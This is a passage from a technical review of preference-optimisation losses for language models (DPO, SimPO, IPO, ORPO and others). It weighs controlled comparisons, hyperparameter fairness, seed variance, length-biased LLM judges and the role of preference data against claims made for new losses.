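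The gap depends on the SFT stage. When the SFT model was trained on only 3% of the usual data, ASFT beat ORPO and SimPO, though not DPO or IPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues reused the settings they had tuned with the full SFT data, so retuning might change this order. For all the losses, 5% to 10% of the SFT data was enough to reach at least 95% of the full-data score.

### Prompt-level bias

Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the gap by how each type of loss treats the average score of a prompt's responses, which they call prompt bias. Suppose a model gives the chosen response a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1. Lowering both scores by 2, to 1 and −1, preserves their ranking and the difference between them, so any pairwise loss is unchanged. For example, −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) stays at 0.13. But the pointwise loss −log σ(r⁺) − log σ(−r⁻) falls from 1.36 to 0.63. The model can therefore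 reduce the pointwise loss by shifting both scores, although the shift doesn't help it tell good responses from bad ones.

Pairwise losses ignore shifts that change the scores of both responses equally. This leaves them open to displacement, where the preferred response becomes less likely during training, but it also means they don't use any of the model's capacity to get the average score right.

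According to this account, the wasted capacity matters only when the task is moderately difficult, because correcting the average then competes with learning difficult rankings. If the task is easy for the model, it can correct the average and still learn the ranking. If the task is very hard, the model lacks the capacity to correct the average at all, so both types of loss perform similarly.

A toy experiment by Gorbatovski and colleagues supports this. They generated 2,000 artificial prompts with two responses each, and trained small networks with one to eight hidden units to rank the responses. In one version, they added 0.9 to the scores of both responses for half of the prompts. Without this bias, all losses gave equal accuracy at every network size. With it, the accuracy of the two types of loss overlapped at one hidden unit, pointwise losses fell behind at three, and they caught up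 above four. The networks trained with pointwise losses had also removed more of the bias.

The evidence from language models is weaker. On Llama 8B, prompt bias was higher after pairwise training, as predicted, but the results for the 3B models were mixed. Tasks were also classified as easy or hard only after the results were known. The paper treats chat as too hard for the 3B model and summarisation as easy for it, but a tie on summarisation is also likely because models trained with nearly every loss win over 90% of comparisons.

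A better test would be to train a much larger model on UltraFeedback, where the account predicts the gap should close. The maths experiments don't settle the question, because the average gap grew from 0.8 points for Qwen 7B to 1.5 points for Qwen 14B, which fits the account only if maths was still fairly hard for the smaller model. All of these experiments used offline training, and Gorbatovski and colleagues don't claim the result carries over to online training.

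### Twenty variants with the same settings

Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The preference pairs came from the model's own solutions to the 7,473 training problems. Li ran DPO and 19 variants with five random seeds each and measured accuracy on 1,319 test problems. Each problem has one correct answer, so no judge model was needed. The table gives some of the results.

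| Loss | Average accuracy | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.2% | +2.4 | 0.093 |
| KTO | 50.5% | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8% | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | Below 0.0001 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, 19 comparisons would produce about one false positive on average even if all the losses were equally good. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.0026. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO at that threshold, and it performed worse. Li concludes that none of the variants beat DPO and that practitioners can safely use the original.

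The losses may still perform differently even though none won by a significant margin. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points missed significance only because of the correction. The uncorrected 95% confidence interval is about 1.3 to 6.9 points. Given how much DPO's results varied between seeds, a variant needed to lead by roughly 6 points to pass the corrected threshold. Li states that five seeds gave an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, which can't be right if a four-point difference wasn't significant.

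Four of the 19 p-values are below 0.05, whereas chance alone would produce about one. The tests aren't independent because they share the same DPO runs, but the pattern suggests that some differences are real. The correction is appropriate for claiming that a new loss is the best, but a developer choosing between two losses that need similar resources would still have some reason to try ORPO.

Three of the leading variants, ORPO, DPOP and Cal-DPO, also include a term that helps keep the probability of the chosen response high. In a separate set of runs at this size, SFT on correct solutions reached 54.4%, higher than any preference loss. Imitating correct answers may therefore be what helped on this task. This is only a hypothesis suggested by the results, but it would also explain why keeping the SFT term hurt ORPO in Gorbatovski and colleagues' chat experiments but not here.

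### The seed bug

Li discovered after the first experiments that changing the random seed had no effect on most runs. The seed should change the order of the training data. But DistributedSampler, the component of the PyTorch software library that shuffles the data, uses seed 0 unless the programmer passes it another value. Li's code didn't pass one, so DPO scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds.

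DPO's three results were identical before Li fixed the bug. Afterwards they were 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%, all below the original figure. SimPO's average fell from 43.4% to 38.7%. The five methods that Li retrained at this size kept the same order, but the gaps between them changed.

This affects one of the paper's main claims, that the choice of loss makes a difference of only about one percentage point. Before the fix, DPO, IPO and KTO were within 1.2 points of each other at this size. After it, they were up to 3.2 points apart, and all three IPO runs beat every DPO run.

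The 100-run experiment also has an unresolved problem. Li reports that 12 of the 20 losses ended with exactly the same training loss on all five seeds, and attributes this to the same bug. But accuracy varied between seeds for every loss, and identical models should have given identical answers because Li always took the model's most likely next token. If some of the runs weren't independent, the p-values are unreliable.

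### SimPO's reversal

Li also compared a smaller set of methods on models of four sizes. SimPO was the worst method at sizes up to 3 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K. Strict scoring accepts an answer only in the expected format, while flexible scoring also accepts other formats.

| Method | 0.5B, strict | 1.5B, strict | 3B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
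|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | Not run | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Li attributes the reversal to model size. The 7B runs used LoRA and most of the smaller ones trained all the weights, but switching to LoRA at 3B made little difference. Li couldn't train all the weights at 7B, so the evidence against LoRA as an explanation is indirect.

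The scoring rule matters more. Under flexible scoring, SimPO drops from first to fourth of the five methods at 7B, behind DPO, IPO and KTO. Its first place under strict scoring seems to reflect better formatting rather than better mathematics. Formatting also explains why every method did so badly at 3B. Before training, the 3B model scored 10.7% under strict scoring and 62.9% under flexible scoring.

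The lead over DPO is also only two points, which could easily be chance. Li reran only the smaller models after fixing the seed bug, so each 7B result amounts to a single run. With 1,319 problems, sampling error alone gives each score a standard error of about one point, and two DPO runs at 3B differed by four points. SimPO's deficits at the smaller sizes are much too large to be chance.

### Was β = 0.1 fair to SimPO?

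Li describes the settings of the 20 losses as each method's published defaults, but Li ran SimPO with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. Meng and colleagues, who introduced SimPO, searched β from 2.0 to 2.5. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) recommends a β of 1.0 to 1.5, with γ near 1.2. Li's β is 10 to 25 times too small by these standards.

SimPO needs a larger β than DPO because it divides each response's log probability by its length. For responses of 100 tokens, a change in log probability has as small an effect in SimPO with β = 0.1 as in DPO with β = 0.001.

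We can calculate the effect from SimPO's formula. Let d be the chosen response's average log probability per token minus the rejected response's. SimPO weights each pair by σ(γ − βd), so the weight falls to one half when d reaches γ/β. In Meng and colleagues' four training setups, γ/β is between 0.12 and 0.8. In Li's it is 5, so the weight falls to one half only when the chosen response's typical token probability is about 148 times the rejected one's.

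| | Weight at d = 0 | Weight at d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, Llama-3-Base (β = 2, γ = 1) | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Li (β = 0.1, γ = 0.5) | 0.62 | 0.60 |

With Li's settings, SimPO gives pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin almost as much weight as difficult pairs, so it keeps lowering the probability of their rejected responses. AdamW, Li's optimiser, can't restore the missing difference in weight. *ξ-DPO* (2026) similarly argues that SimPO is hard to tune because β changes both which pairs dominate training and the size of the gradient. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* found that results varied relatively little with β, but its recommended values are still at least ten times Li's.

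Poor settings probably explain some of SimPO's deficit at 1.5B, but they can't explain the whole pattern, because Li used the same settings at 7B, where SimPO did well under strict scoring. Li argues that tuning is unlikely to change the overall conclusion, but no run tests this, and the training records are a reason to doubt it. SPPO's loss rose to 84, Cal-DPO's ended between 10 and 45, and another variant, BetaDPO, was highly unstable.

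### How far apart the best settings are

The best values of β that Gorbatovski and colleagues found show why giving every loss the same β isn't neutral.

| Loss | Summaries, Llama 3B | Chat, Llama 8B | Chat, Mistral 7B | Maths, Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| IPO | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| SimPO | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| ORPO | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.001 |
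| NCA | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

On the chat task with Llama 8B, the best β for SimPO was over 3,000 times the best β for NCA, so no shared value could suit both. The last column is the closest match to Li's experiment because it also comes from Qwen 2.5 models trained on maths. In that column, the best β was 0.1 for DPO, which is the value Li used, and 20 for SimPO. If the same holds for Li's smaller models, the shared setting favoured DPO.

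Comparing losses at equal settings shows what happens when a developer changes only the loss. It can't show which loss is best, because β has a different meaning in each formula.

Even when every method is tuned, the results can depend on which values researchers try. Meng and colleagues warned that earlier papers had probably tuned their baselines too little, and they searched learning rates separately for every method. For IPO, however, they tried no β below 0.01. With Mistral 7B, IPO won 11.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, almost 10 points behind SimPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues used the same base model and datasets but tried smaller values of β. With β = 0.001, IPO reached 24.5% and slightly beat SimPO.

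The two experiments also differed in their SFT models and in how they sampled responses, so β may not account for the whole change. But the SFT models scored similarly before preference training (8.4% and 6.9%), so the range of β is the most likely explanation. Meng and colleagues' ranges also allowed 12 combinations of settings for DPO and 48 for SimPO, which has the extra setting γ.

Even a wide hyperparameter search can miss a loss's best setting. On maths, SimPO had the lowest score of the four original pairwise losses that Gorbatovski and colleagues compared. Its best β was 20, the largest they tried, so a larger value might have improved its score. On the chat task with Llama 8B, they tried only one learning rate for SimPO, compared with four for ORPO.

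### A broader ranking of algorithms

Spangher and colleagues made over 3,500 training runs with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. For each method and task, they tried 27 combinations of three learning rates, three KL penalty weights and three values of a setting specific to the method. They chose the best runs by reward and by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, and compared those runs' responses with the SFT model's on 200 prompts.

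Their top group is IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and Best-of-N. REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. Its usual refinement is to subtract a baseline from each reward, which reduces noise. Best-of-N trains the model to imitate the best of several sampled responses. The table gives some of the win rates.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
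| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N | 68% | 58% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| SLiC | 48% | 52% |

IPO's place in the top group depends on its summarisation results, because on dialogues it did no better than the SFT model. Each win rate has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so the differences at the top of the summarisation column could be due to chance. The judge model was only 70% accurate. If its mistakes were random, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 4 points, which is too small to detect reliably with 200 prompts.

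This ranking is weaker evidence about losses than it seems. Spangher and colleagues used an online version of DPO that collected new preferences during training, and fresh samples affect results independently of the loss. Their β must be the weight of a separate penalty rather than the usual DPO parameter, because the best DPO runs on summaries used β = 0, which would make the standard DPO loss constant and stop all learning. Many methods did best at the lowest learning rate listed, 0.0000001, so lower rates might have worked even better.

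### Where the studies agree

The three studies agree most clearly that DPO performs well. In one, where the methods were tuned separately, DPO's best result on Llama 8B was within 1.5 points of the highest AlpacaEval 2 score, and it had the highest average maths score. DPO was in Spangher and colleagues' top group, and none of Li's variants beat it convincingly.

Two other studies give some support to the advantage of pairwise losses that Gorbatovski and colleagues found. In Li's 7B runs, the three pairwise losses all beat KTO under strict scoring, but at 1.5B, KTO and Cal-DPO did slightly better than DPO. This is consistent with the advantage depending on the model and the task, but each 7B result comes from a single run, and β = 0.1 may not have suited every loss. KTO also ranked below DPO in Spangher and colleagues' comparison, although their DPO had the benefit of fresh samples.

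Li's finding about other tasks is harder to generalise. The 1.5B models were 19 points apart on GSM8K, but only 0.5 points apart on MATH, which has harder problems, and 0.5 points apart on the average of three general reasoning benchmarks. Li infers that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. This is contradicted by the results of Meng and colleagues, who trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, which is mostly about helpfulness, and tested it on GSM8K. The SFT model scored 46.3%, and preference training changed this to 50.0% with ORPO, 38.7% with DPO and 22.7% with IPO, so the choice of loss can have a large effect on an ability that the training wasn't meant to change.

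## Why do papers report gains that controlled comparisons do not?

DPO does well when one team tunes every loss, yet nearly every paper that introduces a new loss reports beating it, usually by a small margin. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO led DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 percentage points in its own paper, and LSC-DPO, which adjusts β during training, led by 3.5 and 4.9 points in its own paper. Researchers acting in good faith can get leads of this size through several ordinary research habits, even when the new loss is no better.

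### Baselines that get less tuning

Qu and colleagues, who introduced LSC-DPO, measured how much a poor choice of β can lower a baseline's score. They trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with DPO and with LSC-DPO, using five starting values of β for each. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the SFT model scored 6.8%.

| Starting β | DPO | LSC-DPO | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
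| 0.01 | 19.2% | 22.7% | 3.5 |
| 0.05 | 10.4% | 19.6% | 9.2 |
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 19.1% | 10.4 |
| 0.3 | 8.3% | 15.3% | 7.0 |
| 0.8 | 6.6% | 15.2% | 8.6 |

At β = 0.1, a common default, DPO was barely better than no preference training. LSC-DPO's best run beat DPO at that default by 14 points, but Qu and colleagues used β = 0.01 for DPO in their main comparison, which reduced the lead to 3.5 points. Even 3.5 may overstate the advantage, because 0.01 was the lowest value they tried, and Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best DPO result on a similar task with 0.003. When LSC-DPO started from β = 0.1, it only matched DPO at 0.01, so much of its benefit seems to come from correcting a badly chosen β.

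SimPO's lead over DPO shrank when SimPO was a baseline rather than the new method. In Meng and colleagues' paper, SimPO beat DPO on Llama-3-8B by 22.0% to 18.2%. When Qu and colleagues followed the same recipe, SimPO won by only 19.7% to 19.2%, and on Qwen3-8B it lost by 16.8% to 17.2%. Two other baselines fell further between the papers. IPO dropped from 14.4% to 8.6%, and ORPO dropped from 12.2% to 6.4%, below the SFT model. One difference is that Meng and colleagues searched four learning rates for every method, while Qu and colleagues used a single rate throughout.

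### The best of many runs

LSC-DPO steers βρ towards a target value. Qu and colleagues tried eight targets on each model, and their main results use the best one for each, 0.40 for Llama and 0.35 for Qwen. If they had used 0.40 for Qwen too, LSC-DPO's lead over DPO on that model would have been 1.7 points instead of 4.9.

They had already used a separate dataset to narrow the targets to between 0.35 and 0.45, so their search was limited. But averaged over the three targets in that range, the method's lead is 2.4 points on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen, roughly a third to a half smaller than reported.

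Picking the best run inflates a score even if all the settings are equally good. Qu and colleagues put the standard error of an AlpacaEval 2 score at 1.0 to 1.2 points. If eight equally good runs varied independently by that much, the best would on average score about 1.6 points above their true level, while the score of a baseline run only once would not be inflated this way.

The bonus grows slowly with the number of runs, so it can't explain all of the reported gains. Meng and colleagues searched more settings for SimPO than for DPO, but by the same calculation this would add only about 0.7 points to SimPO's lead. The calculation leaves out the greater chance that a larger search includes a setting that really is better.

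Research on generative adversarial networks (GANs) had the same problem. A GAN trains two networks against each other, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. By 2017, researchers had proposed many GAN losses, and Lucic, Kurach and colleagues compared seven of them in *Are GANs Created Equal?* They used the same architecture for all seven, trained on four image datasets and tuned each loss's settings by random search. Their main score was the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares statistical features of generated and real images.

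Most of the losses reached similar scores with enough tuning and restarts. None consistently beat the non-saturating loss from the original GAN paper. Which loss scored best could depend on how many settings the researchers tried, so Lucic and colleagues argued that papers should report the distribution of results instead of the best one. They suspected that many of the published improvements came from larger computing budgets.

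Models with similar scores may still differ. Lucic and colleagues point out that a GAN that only stored its training images would get a perfect score on their measure. Five years after their study, *StudioGAN* (2022), which introduced a shared software library and benchmark, still listed practices that lead to unfair comparisons.

### A single seed

Training a model again with another random seed can change its scores. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of models that reason in Greek, repeated one training configuration with three seeds, and the spread in accuracy invalidated five conclusions already written down. By its estimate, confirming its largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, would take about 11 seeds per method. Confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

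Only accuracy varied much across the three runs. In all three, the model reasoned entirely in Greek, and its reasoning averaged between 132 and 152 words. One seed may therefore be enough to support a claim about a model's behaviour, but not a claim about a few points of accuracy.

The error bars in preference papers usually don't cover variation between training runs. Meng and colleagues give a standard deviation of about 1 point for most AlpacaEval 2 scores, but that reflects the uncertainty from testing one trained model on only 805 prompts. Li's seed bug hid the variation between runs by making supposedly separate runs identical.

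Small test sets add another source of chance. Many papers on reinforcement learning for mathematics use AIME'24, a competition with only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed used to generate answers, and found that a model's score could vary by up to 15 points.

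They then re-evaluated published models under one set of conditions. The table gives averages and standard deviations over ten evaluation runs for some of the models that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7% ± 4.8 | 22.3% ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% ± 6.0 | 21.3% ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% ± 7.7 | 22.7% ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% ± 4.6 | 24.7% ± 6.5 |
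| FastCuRL | 36.3% ± 4.3 | 27.0% ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% ± 6.6 | 30.3% ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. They did confirm DeepScaleR's gains. Reinforcement learning also clearly helped models not yet trained to reason. Oat-Zero-7B, for example, scored 79.4% on the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 64.3% for its base model.

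Hochlehnert and colleagues stress that the improvements on AIME'24 fall within the range of the starting model's own runs. Comparing averages with that range is too strict a test, because an average of ten runs is much more precise than a single run. FastCuRL's lead of 7.6 points is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The repeated runs used only one trained copy of each model, so they don't show how much the results would vary if someone repeated the training.

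Henderson and colleagues raised similar concerns about reinforcement learning in 2018, and Musgrave and colleagues did so in 2020 about metric learning, which trains models to measure how similar two items are. Hochlehnert and colleagues also cite studies of continual learning, active learning and test-time adaptation in which simple, well-tuned baselines outperformed methods from months of published research.

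### Judges that prefer long answers

Most chat benchmarks use a language model as the judge, which tends to rate longer answers higher. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024) measured this effect by changing only the prompt. AlpacaEval 2 compares each model with a GPT-4 baseline, which by definition scores 50% against itself. Prompting the baseline model to give as much detail as possible raised its score to 64.3%, and prompting it to be concise lowered its score to 22.9%. A loss that only made answers longer could therefore look like a large improvement.

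Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's decisions:

P(judge prefers the model's answer) = σ(a + b · tanh(d) + c · h)

Here a is the model's general advantage over GPT-4, d is the difference in length in standard deviations, and b is the effect of length on the judge. Because tanh levels off, extra length matters less and less. The last term accounts for each instruction's difficulty, h. The corrected win rate is the average prediction with the length term set to zero.

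If a = −0.5, b = 1, the difficulty term is zero, and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than GPT-4's, the regression predicts a win rate of 56%. Without the length term, it predicts 38%.

Correcting win rates for answer length can reverse the ranking of preference methods. When Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, CPO beat DPO on raw win rate by 28.8% to 24.9%, but its answers were about 80% longer. After the correction, DPO led by 26.8% to 23.8%.

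With the correction, the GPT-4 scores for the concise and detailed prompts were 41.9% and 51.6%, much closer together than before. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Dubois and colleagues don't claim to have removed other biases, such as a preference for lists or for the judge's own answers. Mistral Large, for example, scored 32.7% with GPT-4 as the judge but 45.5% with itself as the judge. The correction also doesn't account for any value readers get from the extra content of a longer answer.

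### When the judge is withdrawn

A benchmark score can also become impossible to check. OpenAI has retired gpt-4-1106-preview, the GPT-4 version that was the original judge for Arena-Hard's 500 prompts. In October 2026, Qu and colleagues reported using a newer judge, GPT-4.1, to score the Llama-3-8B models that Meng and colleagues had released with SimPO.

They used both the original prompts, where the opponent is an early GPT-4, and the hard prompts from Arena-Hard 2.0, where the opponent is the stronger o3-mini. The table compares the results with Meng and colleagues' figures and gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets. R-DPO is DPO with a length penalty.

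| Training | Original prompts, original judge | Original prompts, GPT-4.1 | Version 2.0 prompts, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.3% (2.6–4.0) | 26.4% (24.5–28.1) | 9.2% (8.4–10.0) |
| CPO | 11.6% (10.4–13.2) | 22.4% (21.1–24.0) | 7.4% (6.7–8.3) |
| SimPO | 23.4% (21.6–25.4) | 20.1% (18.4–22.2) | 1.8% (1.4–2.2) |
| DPO | 15.9% (14.1–18.1) | 16.3% (14.9–17.9) | 2.3% (1.9–2.7) |
| R-DPO | 17.2% (15.7–18.5) | 14.5% (13.2–15.8) | 1.4% (1.1–1.7) |
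| IPO | 17.8% (16.0–19.5) | 13.4% (12.1–14.9) | 1.4% (1.1–1.8) |
| ORPO | 10.8% (9.6–12.3) | 12.4% (11.2–13.6) | 1.1% (0.7–1.5) |
| KTO | 12.5% (10.9–14.2) | 10.3% (9.2–11.4) | 0.7% (0.5–1.0) |
| SLiC-HF | 10.3% (8.9–11.5) | 7.7% (6.8–8.5) | 0.5% (0.3–0.7) |

The original figures come from Meng and colleagues' detailed results. Their main table gives lower figures for CPO (5.8%) and SLiC-HF (6.0%), which suggests a labelling mistake in either the detailed results or the main table.

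Every preference loss improved on the SFT model in the original evaluation, but every one made it worse when GPT-4.1 was the judge. The SFT model's interval doesn't overlap with any other model's on either set of prompts, so the limited number of prompts is unlikely to explain this result.

The reversal happened because the SFT model's score rose to eight times its old value, not because the preference-trained models collapsed. On the original prompts, all the preference-trained models except CPO stayed within 4.4 points of their old scores, and DPO's score barely changed.

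Length doesn't explain this jump. The two models that gained most were the SFT model, which gave the shortest answers in the original evaluation, and CPO, which gave the longest, nearly twice as long. GPT-4.1 may score the SFT model's answers higher for some quality that the old judge did not reward. But Qu and colleagues had to generate new answers from the released models, and a different prompt format or other generation setting could also have helped one model more than the rest. They don't explain the jump. Scoring the original answers with GPT-4.1 would separate the effect of the judge from that of the new answers.

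The re-evaluation shows that a claim as basic as "preference training helped" can depend on the details of one evaluation. It can't show that the original scores were wrong, and nobody can now repeat them with the same judge. It also doesn't show that preference training makes models worse in general. In Qu and colleagues' own runs on AlpacaEval 2, every preference loss except ORPO improved on the SFT model.

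SimPO's claimed advantage over DPO partly held up. On the original prompts, SimPO still led by 3.8 points, about half its original lead, and the intervals didn't overlap. On the newer prompts, DPO was slightly ahead, but the intervals overlapped.

AlpacaEval 2 may have the same problem, because Meng and colleagues list the same retired version of GPT-4 as its judge. Qu and colleagues say they followed the benchmark's official settings, but they don't name the judge in their description of the evaluation.

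### Can small gains add up?

Defenders of new losses can reply that progress often consists of small improvements, and that comparisons too imprecise to confirm these improvements can't rule them out either. They are right about the second point. If each model's AlpacaEval 2 score has a standard error of 1.1 points, an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point gain would take about 15,000 prompts, 19 times as many as the benchmark has. This estimate assumes that the two models' scores vary independently and ignores differences between training runs.

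In RainbowPO, Zhao and colleagues combined parts of several losses to test whether the improvements accumulate. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three passes through the data, adding one change at a time and tuning settings as they went. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 from two judges. Warm-up is the early phase of training in which the learning rate rises. Contextual scaling multiplies the margin by a factor that depends on the reference policy's uncertainty.

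| Method | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Llama-3-70B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.9% | 57.8% |
| + length normalisation | 44.3% | 61.4% |
| + blended reference policy | 47.5% | 61.9% |
| + adjusted warm-up | 48.5% | 63.4% |
| + contextual scaling | 51.7% | 63.9% |

The total gain is 9.8 points with one judge and 6.2 with the other, too large to be evaluation noise. Length normalisation, the blended reference policy and contextual scaling changed the GPT-4 score by +2.4, −1.7 and −0.7 points when added to DPO one at a time. These changes sum to zero, so nearly all of the combined gain must come from the warm-up change, interactions between the components, or the search for good settings.

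Part of the gain also depends on how well the baseline is tuned. After Zhao and colleagues tuned DPO further, its score rose to 43.7%, cutting RainbowPO's lead from 9.8 to 8.0 points. They tuned some of the settings on AlpacaEval 2 itself, so the best-of-many problem applies here too.

SimPO is the harder baseline to beat because it already includes length normalisation. After one pass through the data, RainbowPO and SimPO were nearly tied, at 48.1% and 48.0%, and SimPO was slightly ahead with the Llama judge. After three passes, RainbowPO led by about 3 points with both judges. The additional components therefore seem to help only when training runs longer, and Zhao and colleagues could not explain why. They tested the combination on one base model and one benchmark.

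A component can also help one model and harm another. When Meng and colleagues added length normalisation to DPO, its corrected win rate rose by 5.9 points on Mistral-7B, almost to SimPO's level, but fell by 5.1 points on the instruction-tuned version. They attribute the difference to the data, because length was strongly associated with preference in the first dataset, while chosen and rejected responses had similar lengths in the second. Real gains can build on each other, as RainbowPO suggests, but nobody can predict the combined result by adding up the gains reported in separate papers.

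## Do data and training environment matter more than the loss?

Changing the preference pairs, the reward model or the prompts can improve a model more than a new loss does. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared these changes on Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, by changing one part of preference training at a time and averaging the results over six categories of benchmarks. The SFT model scored 56.8.

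| What changed | What stayed the same | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data: 14 datasets | DPO | 51.5 to 61.0 |
| Algorithm: DPO or PPO | UltraFeedback pairs | 61.0 with DPO, 62.2 with PPO |
| Reward model: two sizes, two sets of training data | PPO on UltraFeedback prompts | 61.6 to 62.8 |
| Prompts: more maths and coding | PPO with each reward model | 0.3 to 0.7 lower |

Ivison and colleagues ranked the quality of the preference data as most important, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. But they compared 14 datasets and only two algorithms. The performance gap between the best and worst of 14 datasets will usually be larger than the gap between two algorithms, even if a typical change of dataset matters no more than a change of algorithm.

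Averaging the differences between all pairs of datasets is fairer than using the gap between the best and worst. Two datasets differ by 2.5 points on average, or by 1.6 without the two Chatbot Arena datasets, which gave the lowest scores. PPO's average lead over DPO, measured on five datasets, was 0.7 points. The choice of dataset still matters more than the choice between PPO and DPO, but by a factor of about two to four, rather than the nearly 14 that the gap between the best and worst datasets would suggest. Li's ranking of model size above training paradigm and loss also depends on the range tested, because the largest model in that study had 14 times as many parameters as the smallest.

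Small choices about data can matter as much as the algorithm. UltraFeedback comes with an overall score for each response and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness. Choosing the preferred responses by the average of the separate scores gave 61.0, compared with 60.3 for the overall score. The 0.7-point difference equals PPO's average lead over DPO. Dataset size mattered less, since UltraFeedback's 61,000 pairs gave better results than two datasets of 500,000 pairs from web forums.

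Comparing DPO with PPO doesn't isolate the effect of the loss either, because PPO also trains a separate reward model and learns from fresh samples, which have their own effect.

The ranking of the factors also depends on what the benchmarks measure. On grade-school maths, a larger reward model raised accuracy by 5 points, while PPO's largest lead over DPO was 2.5 points, so the reward model would rank above the algorithm. Prompts came last in the overall ranking, but when Ivison and colleagues took prompts from the maths benchmark's own training set and used a large reward model, accuracy reached 62%, compared with 46% for the SFT model.

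### Five datasets with one loss

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, trained models with DPO on five public datasets, using the same training settings for each. The table gives some results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. One of the datasets is called ORPO, but here it supplied pairs for DPO.

| Dataset | Average of 14 benchmarks | Instructions (IFEval) | Maths (MATH) | Code (HumanEval) | Science questions (ARC-C) |
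|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.1 | 72.5 | 12.1 | 57.9 | 55.0 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 80.4 | 22.7 | 67.2 | 57.9 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 71.7 | 20.4 | 64.6 | 56.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 71.6 | 18.8 | 61.6 | 56.9 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 73.9 | 14.9 | 59.2 | 54.5 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 69.9 | 15.1 | 70.7 | 45.1 |

Code-Preference-Pairs raised the coding score by nearly 13 points and lowered the score on science questions by 10, while the average barely changed. The effect also depends on the model. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the same dataset raised the coding score by 12 points and left the science score almost unchanged.

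The averages for the five datasets differed by up to 3.8 points on Llama and 2.5 on Qwen. The datasets differ in size, and a single β and learning rate may suit some better than others, so this comparison has the same weakness as a comparison of losses at equal settings.

To find out why some datasets work better, Djuhera and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label the task, difficulty and quality of every prompt. A separate reward model then scored both responses in each pair. In four of the five datasets, it gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. That share was higher in the coding dataset, where mistakes such as syntax errors are easier to spot.

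When a reward model disagrees with a label, the label isn't necessarily wrong, because reward models make mistakes too and some pairs contain nearly identical responses. But Djuhera and colleagues found that pairs ranked in the wrong order were common and made the trained models worse. Such pairs also affect comparisons of losses, since a model learns more from their errors when the loss gives them more weight.

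They then built a new dataset, UltraMix, from the best pairs in all five, selecting for good prompts, useful types of task and reward scores that agreed with the label. Filtering by prompt quality alone or by reward alone wasn't enough. UltraMix is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets, but models trained on it did better on key benchmarks. The loss was the same throughout, so the improvement came from the choice of pairs.

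### Safety under different data and losses

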